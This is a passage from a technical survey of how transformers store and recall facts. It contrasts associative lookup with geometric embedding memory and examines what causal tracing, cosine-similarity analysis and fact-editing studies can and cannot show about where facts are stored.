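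To retrieve a fact such as France's capital, the key has to identify both the subject and the relation. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design in which all embeddings have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the MLP receives the sum of the subject's and relation's embeddings. For every combination of subject and answer, one neuron responds to the subject and to any relation that links the two, then squares its input. If the subject and relation both match, the input is 2 and the output is 4, but if only one matches, the output is 1. The right answer gets a score of 4, and no other answer gets more than 2. This design uses far more neurons than necessary, but it is a clear example of a lookup table, in which particular MLP weights connect France and "capital" to Paris and the embeddings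 contain no information about the connection.

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether an MLP can serve as a model's only store of facts. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen fact-storing MLP, then replaced that MLP with one that held a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines how well the edits succeeded, how they affected paraphrases and how well other facts survived. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. Unlike researchers studying an ordinary language model, they knew where the facts were because they had put them there.

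### Geometric memory

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) developed the geometric alternative for a model with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation randomly matches the subjects one-to-one with the same set of $N$ attributes. The model receives a subject token and a relation token and has to predict the attribute. Since the facts are random, the model can't infer any of them from the others.

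In their design, every attribute has a code, a list of 1s and −1s. A subject's embedding contains the codes for all its attributes, one per relation, while a relation's embedding contains only a number identifying the relation. Attention adds the two embeddings together, and the MLP outputs the code for the subject's attribute under that relation.

Take France as the only subject, with "capital" as relation 1 and "official language" as relation 2. If the code for Paris is (1, −1) and the code for French is (1, 1), the embeddings are:

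- France: (1, −1, 1, 1, 0)
- Capital: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
- Official language: (0, 0, 0, 0, 2)

For France's capital, the MLP receives the sum (1, −1, 1, 1, 1). It treats the first two entries as block 1 and the next two as block 2. If $j$ is the relation's number, the MLP changes each entry $v$ in block $\ell$ to

$$[\,v - 2|\ell - j|\,]_+ - [\,-v - 2|\ell - j|\,]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. In block 1, $\ell = j$, so nothing is subtracted and the entries stay the same. In block 2, the MLP subtracts 2 inside both brackets. The entries are only 1 or −1, so both brackets become zero. Adding the blocks gives (1, −1), the code for Paris. If the relation is "official language", the sum ends in 2 instead, block 1 disappears and the output is (1, 1), the code for French.

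The MLP works as a selector, and none of its weights connect France to Paris. To make the capital Lyon, whose code is (−1, −1), we would change one number in France's embedding and leave the MLP unchanged.

A trained model can store the attributes in superposition instead of in separate blocks. Each subject embedding is then a sum of one vector per attribute, which works as long as a linear map for each relation can recover the right one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that attention can also be the selector, with one head per relation and no MLP.

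#### How the dimension grows

The block design recalls every fact correctly with an embedding dimension of

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width is also on the order of $R \log N$. The logarithm appears because distinguishing $N$ attributes takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and each subject has $R$ attributes. The factor of 6 makes the codes long enough to be easily distinguishable. Among random codes of this length, there is always a set in which the dot product between two different codes is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself. For 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, $d$ is 577, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 48.

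The facts still take up considerable space in the embedding table, which has a row of $d$ numbers for every subject and so grows with $NR \log N$. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup table, but the MLP can stay small because the embedding table holds the facts. They contrast this with a proof by Nichani, Lee and Bietti for random, fixed embeddings, in which the attention or MLP weights need roughly $NR$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

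The result assumes that every subject is a single token, the model has one layer and each question involves one relation. It is most useful when there are far fewer relations than subjects. It is also only an existence proof, so it does not show that training produces anything similar.

### Tests on trained models

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. As a control, they froze the input embeddings at random values in some models, so that only the other weights could learn the facts. With learned embeddings, the models recalled every fact at 128 dimensions or more, for any number of relations tested. With frozen embeddings, they needed at least 512 dimensions to do the same for 16 relations.

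The required dimension $d$ also grew differently with learned and frozen embeddings. The researchers fixed the number of relations at 8 and searched for the smallest $d$ that gave 95% accuracy as the number of subjects $N$ rose from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, $d$ grew in proportion to $\log N$. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to $N$ when the MLP's width was fixed, and to $\sqrt{N}$ when the width grew with $d$. We would expect both frozen results if the MLP needs a parameter count proportional to $N$, since its parameter count is proportional to $d$ when its width is fixed and to $d^2$ when its width grows with $d$.

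#### Linear readout

If subject embeddings contain the attributes, a linear map for each relation should recover them. The researchers fitted these maps on some subjects and tested them on others. Accuracy was nearly perfect with learned embeddings, provided the model had enough dimensions, and fell to chance with frozen ones.

The fall to chance is unavoidable because random vectors can't contain information about random facts, but it is still a useful control. The frozen models could recall all the facts at a high enough dimension, so good recall doesn't guarantee that the attributes are readable from the embeddings. When the attributes are readable, training must have encoded them in the embeddings.

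#### Swapping one attribute

The model might not use a readable attribute. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues used the linear maps to make the smallest change to a subject's vector that would give the subject a new attribute for one relation. They measured how often the model output the new attribute for that relation ($A$) and how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same ($C$), and combined the two as $\sqrt{AC}$.

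The scores were high in all models with enough dimensions, which supports the idea that the model selects one attribute from several in the same vector. However, the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried keeping different numbers of directions in the linear map and reported the best score for each model. They varied the number because the smallest change is sensitive to noise in the map's weak directions.

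#### New facts with the same MLP

The most direct test was to freeze the trained model, invent a completely new set of random facts and calculate subject embeddings that would encode them. If $W_1, \ldots, W_R$ are the linear maps for the relations, placed side by side in one matrix, each new embedding is

$$s = t\,[\,W_1 \mid \cdots \mid W_R\,]^+$$

where $t$ lists the subject's new attribute vectors and $^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the smallest embedding that fits. An MLP that had memorised the original facts should perform at chance on the new ones. Instead, the model reached substantial accuracy without any retraining. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy in the models with frozen embeddings.

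This is strong evidence that the MLP had learned a general way to select attributes. Accuracy was not perfect, so the linear maps may miss part of how the model encodes a fact.

#### The kinds of mistakes

Models with too few dimensions also tended to mix up a subject's attributes. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, a model with learned embeddings got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, like answering "French" when asked for the capital in the example. In a frozen model with similar accuracy (55%), only 39% of errors were of this kind, and random guessing would produce them 0.37% of the time. The pattern fits a selector that fails to isolate one attribute from a mixture.

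#### Pretrained language models

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to predict the answer's output vector from the hidden state at the last subject token. They repeated the test on three models with an established set of Wikipedia facts. This time they averaged the hidden states over the subject's tokens and kept only facts the model answered correctly. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right answer first in the whole vocabulary for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

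However, the researchers didn't intervene on these models, so the probes show only that the information is present. The information was also harder to read from the input embeddings than from the middle and later layers, so the early layers of a large model may have to build the mixture of attributes before later layers can select from it.

### Facts that depend on each other

Random facts test whether a model can store attributes in its embeddings, but real facts are often connected. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied a model's memory of connected facts by training it on the links in a graph. They compare two ways to score a link between items $u$ and $v$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the embedding of $u$:

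$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^T W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

In the associative version, the embeddings are arbitrary and $W$ contains the links. In the geometric version, training arranges the embeddings so that items close together in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. This geometry is different in kind from that of a subject embedding that contains a list of attributes, though in both cases the embeddings hold the information.

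The main test used a graph with many separate paths leading out from a central point. Given the far end of a path, the model had to name the first step from the centre. With a lookup table, the model would have to trace the path back one link at a time, up to ten links in the longest paths, and training gave it no help with the intermediate steps. Transformers still reached up to 100% accuracy on paths they had not been trained to follow. This may be because the embeddings of a path's first and last points had higher cosines with each other than with those of points on other paths.

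The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained the model only on individual links, so it didn't require whole paths in the training data. Associative storage was also possible, since in smaller graphs the same kinds of model could learn the links with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer. It was even easier to learn, forming within two training steps in some cases, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't yet explain why training produces the geometric arrangement.

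They think the associative view is sufficient for unconnected facts. Results with random facts suggest otherwise, at least for the simpler kind of geometry in which embeddings contain attributes.

#### Edits that reach other facts

If a model stores "A's husband is B" and "B's wife is A" as separate entries, editing one shouldn't affect the other. Language models do often fail to infer a fact from its reverse, a problem called the reversal curse.

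In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of storage matters. They trained 12-layer models with about 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families, leaving out the mother and father facts for half of them. All the models memorised the training facts, but only some of those trained with relatively strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, could infer the missing ones.

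The successful models had a bilinear structure in their middle layers. For subject state $s$ and object state $o$, a matrix $M_r$ for each relation gives a score that is high when the fact is true:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^T M_r\, o = o^T M_r^T s$$

The transposed matrix $M_r^T$ gives the same score with subject and object reversed, so the matrix for "husband" can also identify wives. Multiplying matrices combines relations, so the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" can identify fathers. Both operations worked in a successful model. In its best layer, the bilinear scores identified the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing within the family.

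Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the MLP output weights in one layer so that the model would name a different husband for a woman. The edit worked in nearly every case, whether or not the model had the bilinear structure, but it changed the reversed fact and the facts about the children's father only in models with that structure. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear scores explained 93.9% of the variance in how well edits spread to related facts.

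This correlation doesn't show that the structure causes the edits to spread, since a training run that learns how the relations fit together could produce both. The best layers to edit (1 to 4) also came before those where the structure was clearest (6 to 9), much as causal traces fail to identify the best layers for editing in larger models. Still, the result is hard to explain if the model stores each fact as a separate entry in a table.

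### What a causal trace would show

The following predictions come from reasoning about the two designs, not from experiments. In a one-layer model that strictly follows either design, information about the subject reaches the answer by a single route, from the subject's embedding through the attention output at the relation token to the MLP output at that token.

Suppose noise changes the first block of France's embedding from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). In the geometric design, this damages the fact itself, so the selector outputs the wrong code. In the associative design, noise on the subject damages the key, so the lookup fails. In both designs, restoring either the clean attention output or the clean MLP output fixes the problem. The MLP therefore has the maximum possible indirect effect in both, although in the geometric design it contains no facts about France.

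Severing the MLP doesn't distinguish the two theories either. If we restore the attention output but hold the MLP output at its corrupted value, both models lose the answer. An MLP peak is therefore compatible with both theories.

The early MLP peak in real models occurs at the last subject token. In subject-first prompts, the masking rule prevents an MLP there from selecting by relation, so the peak needs a slightly different explanation. The MLP could look up the subject's attributes and add them to the hidden state, as an associative memory would. It could also convert attributes already in the state into a form that attention can read. In either case, restoring the MLP's output would help recover the answer.

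Names that span several tokens are a better reason to expect some associative storage. Cleopatra's Needle and the Space Needle share the embedding of "Needle", so it can't specify a single city. Some weights in later layers must connect the combination of "Space" and "Needle" with Seattle. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the geometric structure may form in intermediate layers in real models. If so, one model could use a lookup to add attributes to the subject's state and a selector to read from it.

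Changing weights would distinguish the theories more clearly than restoring states. Removing one outer product from a lookup table should mainly affect one fact, whereas damaging a selector should affect the same relation for many subjects. Switching off relation-specific neurons in Llama-2 also affected facts about subjects that the researchers hadn't used to find those neurons. We would expect this from a selector, but neurons that promote a type of answer could have the same effect.

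### What a cosine analysis would show

One might expect relation clustering to be a sign of geometric memory, but the designs give the opposite result. Take 4,096 subjects and two relations, and compare the vectors that the MLP receives. In the associative design, each vector is the sum of a subject embedding and a relation embedding, both of length one. In the geometric design, the subject contributes 144 entries of 1 or −1, and the relation contributes a single entry of 1 or 2. The average cosines are then approximately:

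| Pair of facts | Associative design | Geometric design |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different subjects | 0.5 | 0.017 |
| Different relations, different subjects | 0 | 0.014 |
| Different relations, same subject | 0.5 | 0.997 |

The gap between same-relation and different-relation pairs is about 0.5 for the lookup table and 0.003 for the geometric memory. The gap depends on the size of the relation's contribution. Multiplying that contribution by 10 in the geometric design and adjusting the MLP to compensate would widen the gap without moving any facts. Relation clustering at this point is therefore weak evidence of where the facts are stored.

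Comparing subject embeddings directly isn't much better. In the associative design, the embeddings are arbitrary, so their cosines are near zero. In the geometric design with one-to-one relations, no two subjects have the same attribute for the same relation, so their codes are unrelated and the cosines also average about zero. If subjects can share attributes, the expected cosine is roughly the fraction they share. Two cities in the same country that differ on nine other relations would have a cosine of only about 0.1. A linear readout would detect the attributes in all these cases because it tests one relation at a time.

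A cosine test can miss even a geometry based on connections. In some models, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a zigzag pattern, in which directly linked items had low or negative cosines while items two links apart were similar. Suppose four items in a row have one-number embeddings of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Every linked pair has a cosine of −1, but a layer that multiplies the two embeddings together and then by −1 gives each linked pair a high score. The embeddings still contain information about the links, although the cosines suggest that linked items are unrelated or opposed.

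A high cosine between two items is more informative when the model never saw them together, as with the two ends of a path. If facts were stored under arbitrary keys, there would be no reason to expect such pairs to be more similar than others, so finding that they clearly are is evidence of geometric memory.

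## Comparing the two methods on the same facts

An MLP peak in a causal trace and a gap in cosine similarity could support or undermine each other as descriptions of recall, although neither establishes where facts are stored. To find out, we need to express both measurements in terms of the same hidden state.

### Three parts of a hidden state

Take the hidden states of many facts at one layer and one token, such as the final prompt token. We can write the state of a fact $f$ with relation $r$ as

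$$h_f = \mu + \rho_r + \delta_f$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the relation averages, $\rho_r$ is relation $r$'s average minus $\mu$, and $\delta_f$ is the remainder, which is specific to the fact. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the vector for France's capital was (10, 1, 0.2). Its common part is (10, 0, 0), its relation part is (0, 1, 0) and its specific part is (0, 0, 0.2). *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits hidden states similarly, using averages for a token's position and for the text around it. This kind of split resembles analysis of variance (ANOVA), a statistical method that divides variation among several factors.

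Relation clustering mainly measures the relation part. Centring removes $\mu$. Suppose that there are many relations, that every relation part has squared length $P$ and every specific part has squared length $D$, and that all these parts point in unrelated directions. The centred cosine is then about $P/(P+D)$ for two facts with the same relation and about zero for two facts with different relations, so

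$$G \approx \frac{P}{P+D}$$

If $P$ is 3 and $D$ is 1, the gap is 0.75. The specific parts only dilute it.

Causal tracing with a corrupted subject mainly tests the specific part. The relation words are intact, so the model can still compute $\rho_r$ at the final token, and the corrupted state is roughly $\mu + \rho_r + \delta_f^*$, with a scrambled specific part $\delta_f^*$. Restoring the clean state changes it by

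$$h_f - h_f^* \approx \delta_f - \delta_f^*$$

The common and relation parts cancel. Even if the model couldn't answer without the relation part, restoring it would have no effect, because the corrupted run already contains it.

Causal tracing corrupts the subject and keeps the relation fixed, while the clustering measure compares relations and averages over subjects.

Some evidence suggests that the relation part does survive. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that read from the relation words and promote many possible answers for that relation, whatever the subject. Patching the strongest of these heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that they don't depend on the subject even indirectly. The cancellation also depends on not adding noise to the relation words. When Meng and colleagues extended the noise to the token after the subject, the indirect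 effects became somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the model losing some ability to read the relation.

When the subject comes first in the prompt, $\rho_r$ at the last subject token can reflect only the kind of subject. Noise destroys both this information and the part specific to the individual subject. Replacing France with Italy changes only the specific part, so swapping subjects matches the decomposition better at that token.

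An experimenter can instead test the relation part by corrupting the relation words, as Liu and colleagues did. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tests both parts with the same methods. It derives relation directions from prompts with the same entity and different relations, and entity directions from prompts with the same relation and different entities. Across four model architectures and eight families of prompts, relation information began to control the output at an earlier depth than entity information. The relation directions still worked in late layers, but entity information determined the output when the two conflicted.

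### Where the decomposition is approximate

The equation itself always holds, because $\delta_f$ is defined as the remainder. The approximation is in treating the parts as "relation" and "fact". The relation part also contains any wording or answer type that a relation's facts share, and the specific part combines two things that we can separate if every subject appears with every relation:

$$h_{s,r} = \mu + \rho_r + \alpha_s + \iota_{s,r}$$

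Here $\alpha_s$ is the subject's effect, and $\iota_{s,r}$ is an interaction that depends on the combination of subject and relation. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for France's capital and Italy's language, and −1 for France's language and Italy's capital. It averages zero for each country and each relation, so it belongs entirely to the interaction.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a test for such interactions that compares two models of the hidden states. One only adds up separate effects, and the other allows a different average for every combination. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a version for three variables, with an interaction for each pair and another for all three.

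Recall can work without a large interaction. If "France" promotes "Paris" and "French", and "capital" promotes "Paris" and "Rome", adding the two makes "Paris" the strongest candidate. How far the additive version holds at a given layer therefore has to be measured.

The size of a part doesn't determine its importance, because later layers can amplify a small specific part and leave a large relation part unused.

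### What each combination of results would mean

Suppose we trace a set of facts by corrupting their subjects, and measure relation clustering at the same layer and token. There are four possible combinations:

| | Strong clustering | Weak clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Large indirect effect | Subject-specific information here can restore the answer, and facts with the same relation share a direction. This wouldn't show that the shared direction helps to restore it. | Subject-specific information here can restore the answer, and facts with the same relation share little. This wouldn't show that the model fails to represent the relation. |
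| Small indirect effect | Facts with the same relation share a direction, but restoring the subject-specific part doesn't help. This wouldn't show that the model ignores the state. | Neither method finds anything here. This wouldn't show that the state is irrelevant, because the model may need it together with another state. |

Strong clustering with a small tracing effect is probably the easiest combination to misread. In the relation-only stage that Wang and colleagues found in Mistral-7B, for example, an ordinary trace would make the states look unimportant, although transplanting them could change which relation the model answered about. But as Nabi points out, the same combination could also come from a direction with no causal role, so we would need to corrupt the relation to tell these cases apart.

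The geometric memory described earlier produces a large effect with weak clustering. A large effect and strong clustering can occur together without any connection between them, so finding both does not confirm that they are linked. For example, at the last layer of the final prompt token, the indirect effect always equals the total effect. If each relation has its own type of answer, the states there may well cluster by relation.

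### Facts that change over time

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of measurement on facts with dates, such as who was president of the United States in a given year. They traced 500 facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly, adding noise to the subject in one set of traces and to the date in another. They also measured the cosine at each layer between the hidden states of two prompts about the same subject, one with an old date and one with a new date. The cosine measurement compares dates instead of relations, so it doesn't test for relation clustering, but the logic is similar.

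The two measurements agree at the last subject token. When noise was added to the subject, restoring the MLP output at layer 4 raised the probability by 0.549. The early MLP layers at that token had negligible effects when the noise was on the date instead. The cosine between the token's states under the two dates was at least 0.97 from layer 4 to layer 8, so changing the date barely changed the state's direction.

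The two methods diverge at the final prompt token. With noise on the date, restoring the attention output at layer 10 gained 0.356, so the date already mattered to the answer by that layer. Yet the cosine between the two dates rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and fell to about 0.70 only in the upper ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that information about the subject, which is the same for both dates, arrives through attention at layer 16 and temporarily dominates the state. If so, the cosine rose because the shared part of the state grew, and the state still contained the information about the date.

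They also draw a conclusion about editing. For an edit $\Delta W$ and the MLP inputs $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ under the two dates,

$$\lVert \Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}} \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, \lVert k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

They treat the last factor as roughly zero and conclude that no edit at this token can give different values for different dates. The inequality is correct, but the factor isn't negligible, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 differ by about 24% of that length. The limit is strict only when the date comes after the subject, because the masking rule then makes the two states identical.

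AlphaEdit, an existing method that edits MLP layers at this token, received the old and new answers as separate edits. On a version of CounterFact with dates added, it got both answers right for 46.8% of records in Llama-3 and 99.8% in GPT-J. Either the small differences between the states were enough to separate the dates, or later layers separated them. The paper's own method relies on later layers to do this. It writes one vector that has to work for both dates, and it got both answers right for 82.4% of the same records in Llama-3.

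Huang and colleagues also took a model edited with this method and blocked its final token from attending to the date in 100 records. Blocking layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of records with both answers right from 74% to 23%. Blocking layers 9 to 15, where the traces had peaked, made almost no difference, presumably because the date had already reached the final token. A trace can therefore peak later than the step the model depends on, at least in an edited model.

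*Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) gives a different account of dates, also based on tracing. Restoring the subject and year tokens together brought the largest recovery, so the paper concludes that the model fuses the date into the subject, treating "subject in year" almost as a single entity. But restoring them together can't show which token holds the date. And if the year follows the subject's name, the masking rule prevents the name's tokens from containing it.

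### Information flow and similarity at the final token

A more direct link between the two kinds of measurement comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each answer, they blocked attention from the final token to the subject and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They then sorted the answers into three groups:

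| Group | Number of answers | Average cosine at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | about 0.2 |
| Wrong, strongly dependent on the subject | 1,406 | about 0.2 |
| Wrong, weakly dependent on the subject | 7,381 | about 0.5 |

A wrong answer counted as strongly dependent if blocking changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. For example, a model might wrongly give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it associates him with the city.

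The cosines compare states at the final prompt token within each group. All three averages were about 0.9 in the early layers and fell as information about the subjects arrived. These are uncentred cosines, so we can estimate them as $S/(S+D)$, where $S$ is the squared length of the part the states share and $D$ is the squared length of the part specific to each state. At a cosine of 0.9, $D$ is about a ninth of $S$. At 0.5 the two are equal, and at 0.2 $D$ is four times as large as $S$.

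So a stronger flow of information from the subject goes with *lower* similarity. The decomposition predicts this, although one might expect important states to cluster strongly. The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B.

Part of the link exists because the researchers used attention blocking to define the groups. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but point out that corrupting the subject's states or the final token's states also had larger effects in the two groups with low cosines. The groups could also differ in ways unrelated to information flow. If the weakly dependent errors came mostly from one relation, or repeated a few common names, that would make their states more alike. And because the cosines mix four relations, we can't tell from them how much of the shared part belongs to a relation.

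Correct answers and strongly dependent errors have similar hidden states, which also limits what either method can establish about stored facts. On a standard measure of separation between groups, where 1 is clear separation and 0 is overlap, the two scored 0.002 at the final token. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on learned associations, regardless of whether the answer is true.

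### Grouping by traces and by edited weights

Causal traces can themselves reveal groups of facts. In *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) generated over 120,000 statements about 34 concepts, including levels of biological classification, human organ systems and car systems. They traced the statements that GPT-2 models completed correctly. For each concept, they ranked the layers by the average effect of restoring their MLP outputs at the last subject token, then compared the rankings.

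In GPT-2 XL, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 among the bird concepts and 0.76 among the dog concepts, but only 0.11 between either group and a baseline of miscellaneous facts. However, the correlation between birds and car systems was 0.62, even though the subjects have little in common. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written both sets of statements in a similar format, while the baseline came from an older dataset. Much of the contrast with the baseline could therefore come from how the statements were written. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation between birds and car systems (0.91) was almost as high as the correlation among bird concepts (0.92).

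Burger and colleagues found no separate region for each concept. The MLP effect was largest at layer 5 for the American crow, layer 4 for its genus, layer 16 for the crow family and layer 5 for perching birds. They conclude that concepts are localized only broadly, if at all, and caution that most effects were below 10 percentage points. They didn't compare hidden states by cosine similarity, so we don't know whether concepts with similar traces also have similar vectors.

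Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for groups in the weights. They used ROME to make single edits for many relations, compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to identify the relation:

| Number of relations | Random baseline | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 99.4% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
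| 10 | 10.3% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 56.7% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 64.9% | 57.2% | 26.6% |

A weight change made at a layer chosen by tracing can therefore contain information about the relation. But ROME computes each change from the subject, the prompt and the new object, so some of this information may come from the answer type. A separate method could identify the new object from the edited weights with over 96% accuracy in all three models. More importantly, an algorithm inserted these facts, so they don't show how training arranges facts in the same matrix.

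The same study also used cosines, but to detect edits. In the two GPT models, editing made the rows of the edited matrix much more similar to each other, by a factor of more than 175 for one relation in GPT-2 XL. The similarity did not increase significantly in Llama-3. Over 80% of the rows of the ROME update pointed the same way in the GPT models, whereas in Llama-3 about half pointed each way. This similarity comes from how the edit changes the matrix, not from relation clustering.

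### Three senses of compatibility

Results from causal tracing and cosine geometry are compatible at least in the weak sense that they don't contradict each other, because the two methods mainly test different parts of the state. Any contradiction would have to come from claims that people base on the results, such as "the fact is in this MLP layer" and "the fact is in the embeddings". Neither a trace nor a cosine establishes either claim.

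A stronger standard is that both methods identify the same layers and tokens. The evidence for this is fairly good for a subject's attributes. In GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found the peak MLP effects at the last subject token in layers 3 to 8, while the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues could read an athlete's sport from that token from about layer 7 to layer 17. We would expect this order if MLP layers add attributes that become readable soon afterwards. For the relation itself, the masking rule prevents agreement at the early site in subject-first prompts. The agreement in Mistral at the final token is more relevant, but it depends on corrupting the relation.

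Even when the two methods agree on location, the geometry may not be what causes the model's behavior. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) applies a similar combination of methods to models that process images and text. It first identified layers whose states matched a relational solution to a task, then patched individual attention heads. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and the strongest were in the second half of the network. *Context Is King* (2026) examines relations that the prompt defines. It states explicitly that its patching identifies an operation and its depth, but doesn't show that the geometric arrangement it found produces the effect.

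The most demanding sense is that one result predicts the other. Cheang and colleagues provide the best evidence, since the groups with stronger information flow had lower cosines, but they compared group averages and did not predict results for individual facts. Popovič and Färber report that a relation's specificity predicts both how well a classifier identifies it and how strongly its features concentrate in a few attention heads. Neither of these is a causal effect, so their finding doesn't test whether one method predicts the other. Two other findings give reason for doubt. Cosine barely helped to predict which function vectors would transfer between prompts, and Hase and colleagues found that traces barely helped to predict where edits work. Prediction for individual facts is therefore largely untested, and I would not assume that it holds.

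### One experiment for all three senses

A decisive experiment would need relations with the same subjects and the same type of answer. One suitable set uses "capital of" and "largest city of" for 20 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Turkey, and "born in" and "died in" for 180 well-known people who were born and died in different cities. Every answer is a city, and the 200 subjects have two facts each, for a total of 400.

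Each fact needs six wordings, three with the subject first and three with the relation first. The experimenter would keep only the facts that the model gets right in every wording, then use half the subjects to choose layers and the other half to test them. To measure the cosine gap, the experimenter would compare relations separately for countries and for people, using only pairs that differ in subject, answer and wording.

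At every layer, at both the last subject token and the final prompt token, the experimenter would then make three changes to the prompt about Turkey's capital:

- **Swap the subject:** insert the state from the prompt about Australia's capital, and measure the shift from "Ankara" to "Canberra".
- **Swap the relation:** insert the state from the prompt about Turkey's largest city, and measure the shift from "Ankara" to "Istanbul".
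- **Swap only the relation part:** add $\rho_{\text{largest city}} - \rho_{\text{capital}}$ to the original state, and measure the same shift.

All three would use the logit difference between the two cities. Random changes of the same size would show how much any disturbance shifts the answer. Invented countries would help show whether clustering requires stored facts. Comparing the additive model with the full one would show how much of the state is interaction.

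Subject-first prompts with the same wording up to the end of the subject's name also provide a built-in check, because swapping the relation at the last subject token must have no effect.

| Sense | Result that would count against compatibility |
|---|---|
| No contradiction | At layers with strong clustering, swapping the whole state changes the relation, but swapping the relation part does no more than a random change. This would contradict the claim that the clustering direction carries the relation. |
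| Same layers and tokens | Clustering and the effect of swapping the relation first appear at different tokens, or at layers further apart than the variation between wordings can explain. |
| Prediction | For new subjects, the size of the specific part doesn't help to predict the effect of swapping the subject, once we know the layer and the model's confidence in the clean run. |

Benz and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could move a trace's peak by several layers. If the traces varied that much from wording alone, a difference of two or three layers between the methods would mean little.

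The number of subjects matters most for prediction. With 200 subjects in the test half, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which is 4% of the variance. The set above leaves only 100, which would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28, so a null result would rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.
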